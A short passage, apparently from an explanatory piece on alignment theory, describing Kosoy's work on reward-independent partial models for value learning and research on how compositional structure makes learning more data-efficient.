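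Kosoy has explained that building a model step by step requires some notion of a partial model. The infra-Bayesian notion depends heavily on the reward function, because the reward determines which case is worst, but she expects the building process to depend on it much less. This was one motive for her work on predicting sets of acceptable labels, which don't involve a reward. A notion of partial model that doesn't depend on reward would suit a value learner, which has to start modelling Dana before it knows her utility function.

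Kosoy found, in results she left out of the paper, that her version of the Littlestone dimension behaves well when one splits a class of hypotheses in certain ways. But her attempts to turn this into efficient compositional algorithms "haven't produced much so far", and she is now more optimistic about other approaches.

Research on ordinary learning offers some encouragement. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* studies how to predict the result of a long sequence of computational steps. A learner that splits the sequence into shorter ones, learns to solve those and combines the solutions needs far less data than one that learns the whole task directly. However, needing less data does not by itself make the computation fast.

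*Position* (2025) argues that compositional structure explains how deep neural networks can represent complicated functions compactly, but that researchers understand much less about how networks learn these representations efficiently. In practice, hints about the structure, such as the intermediate steps, often make learning much easier. Telling an assistant to model Dana's work and home life separately would be such a hint.
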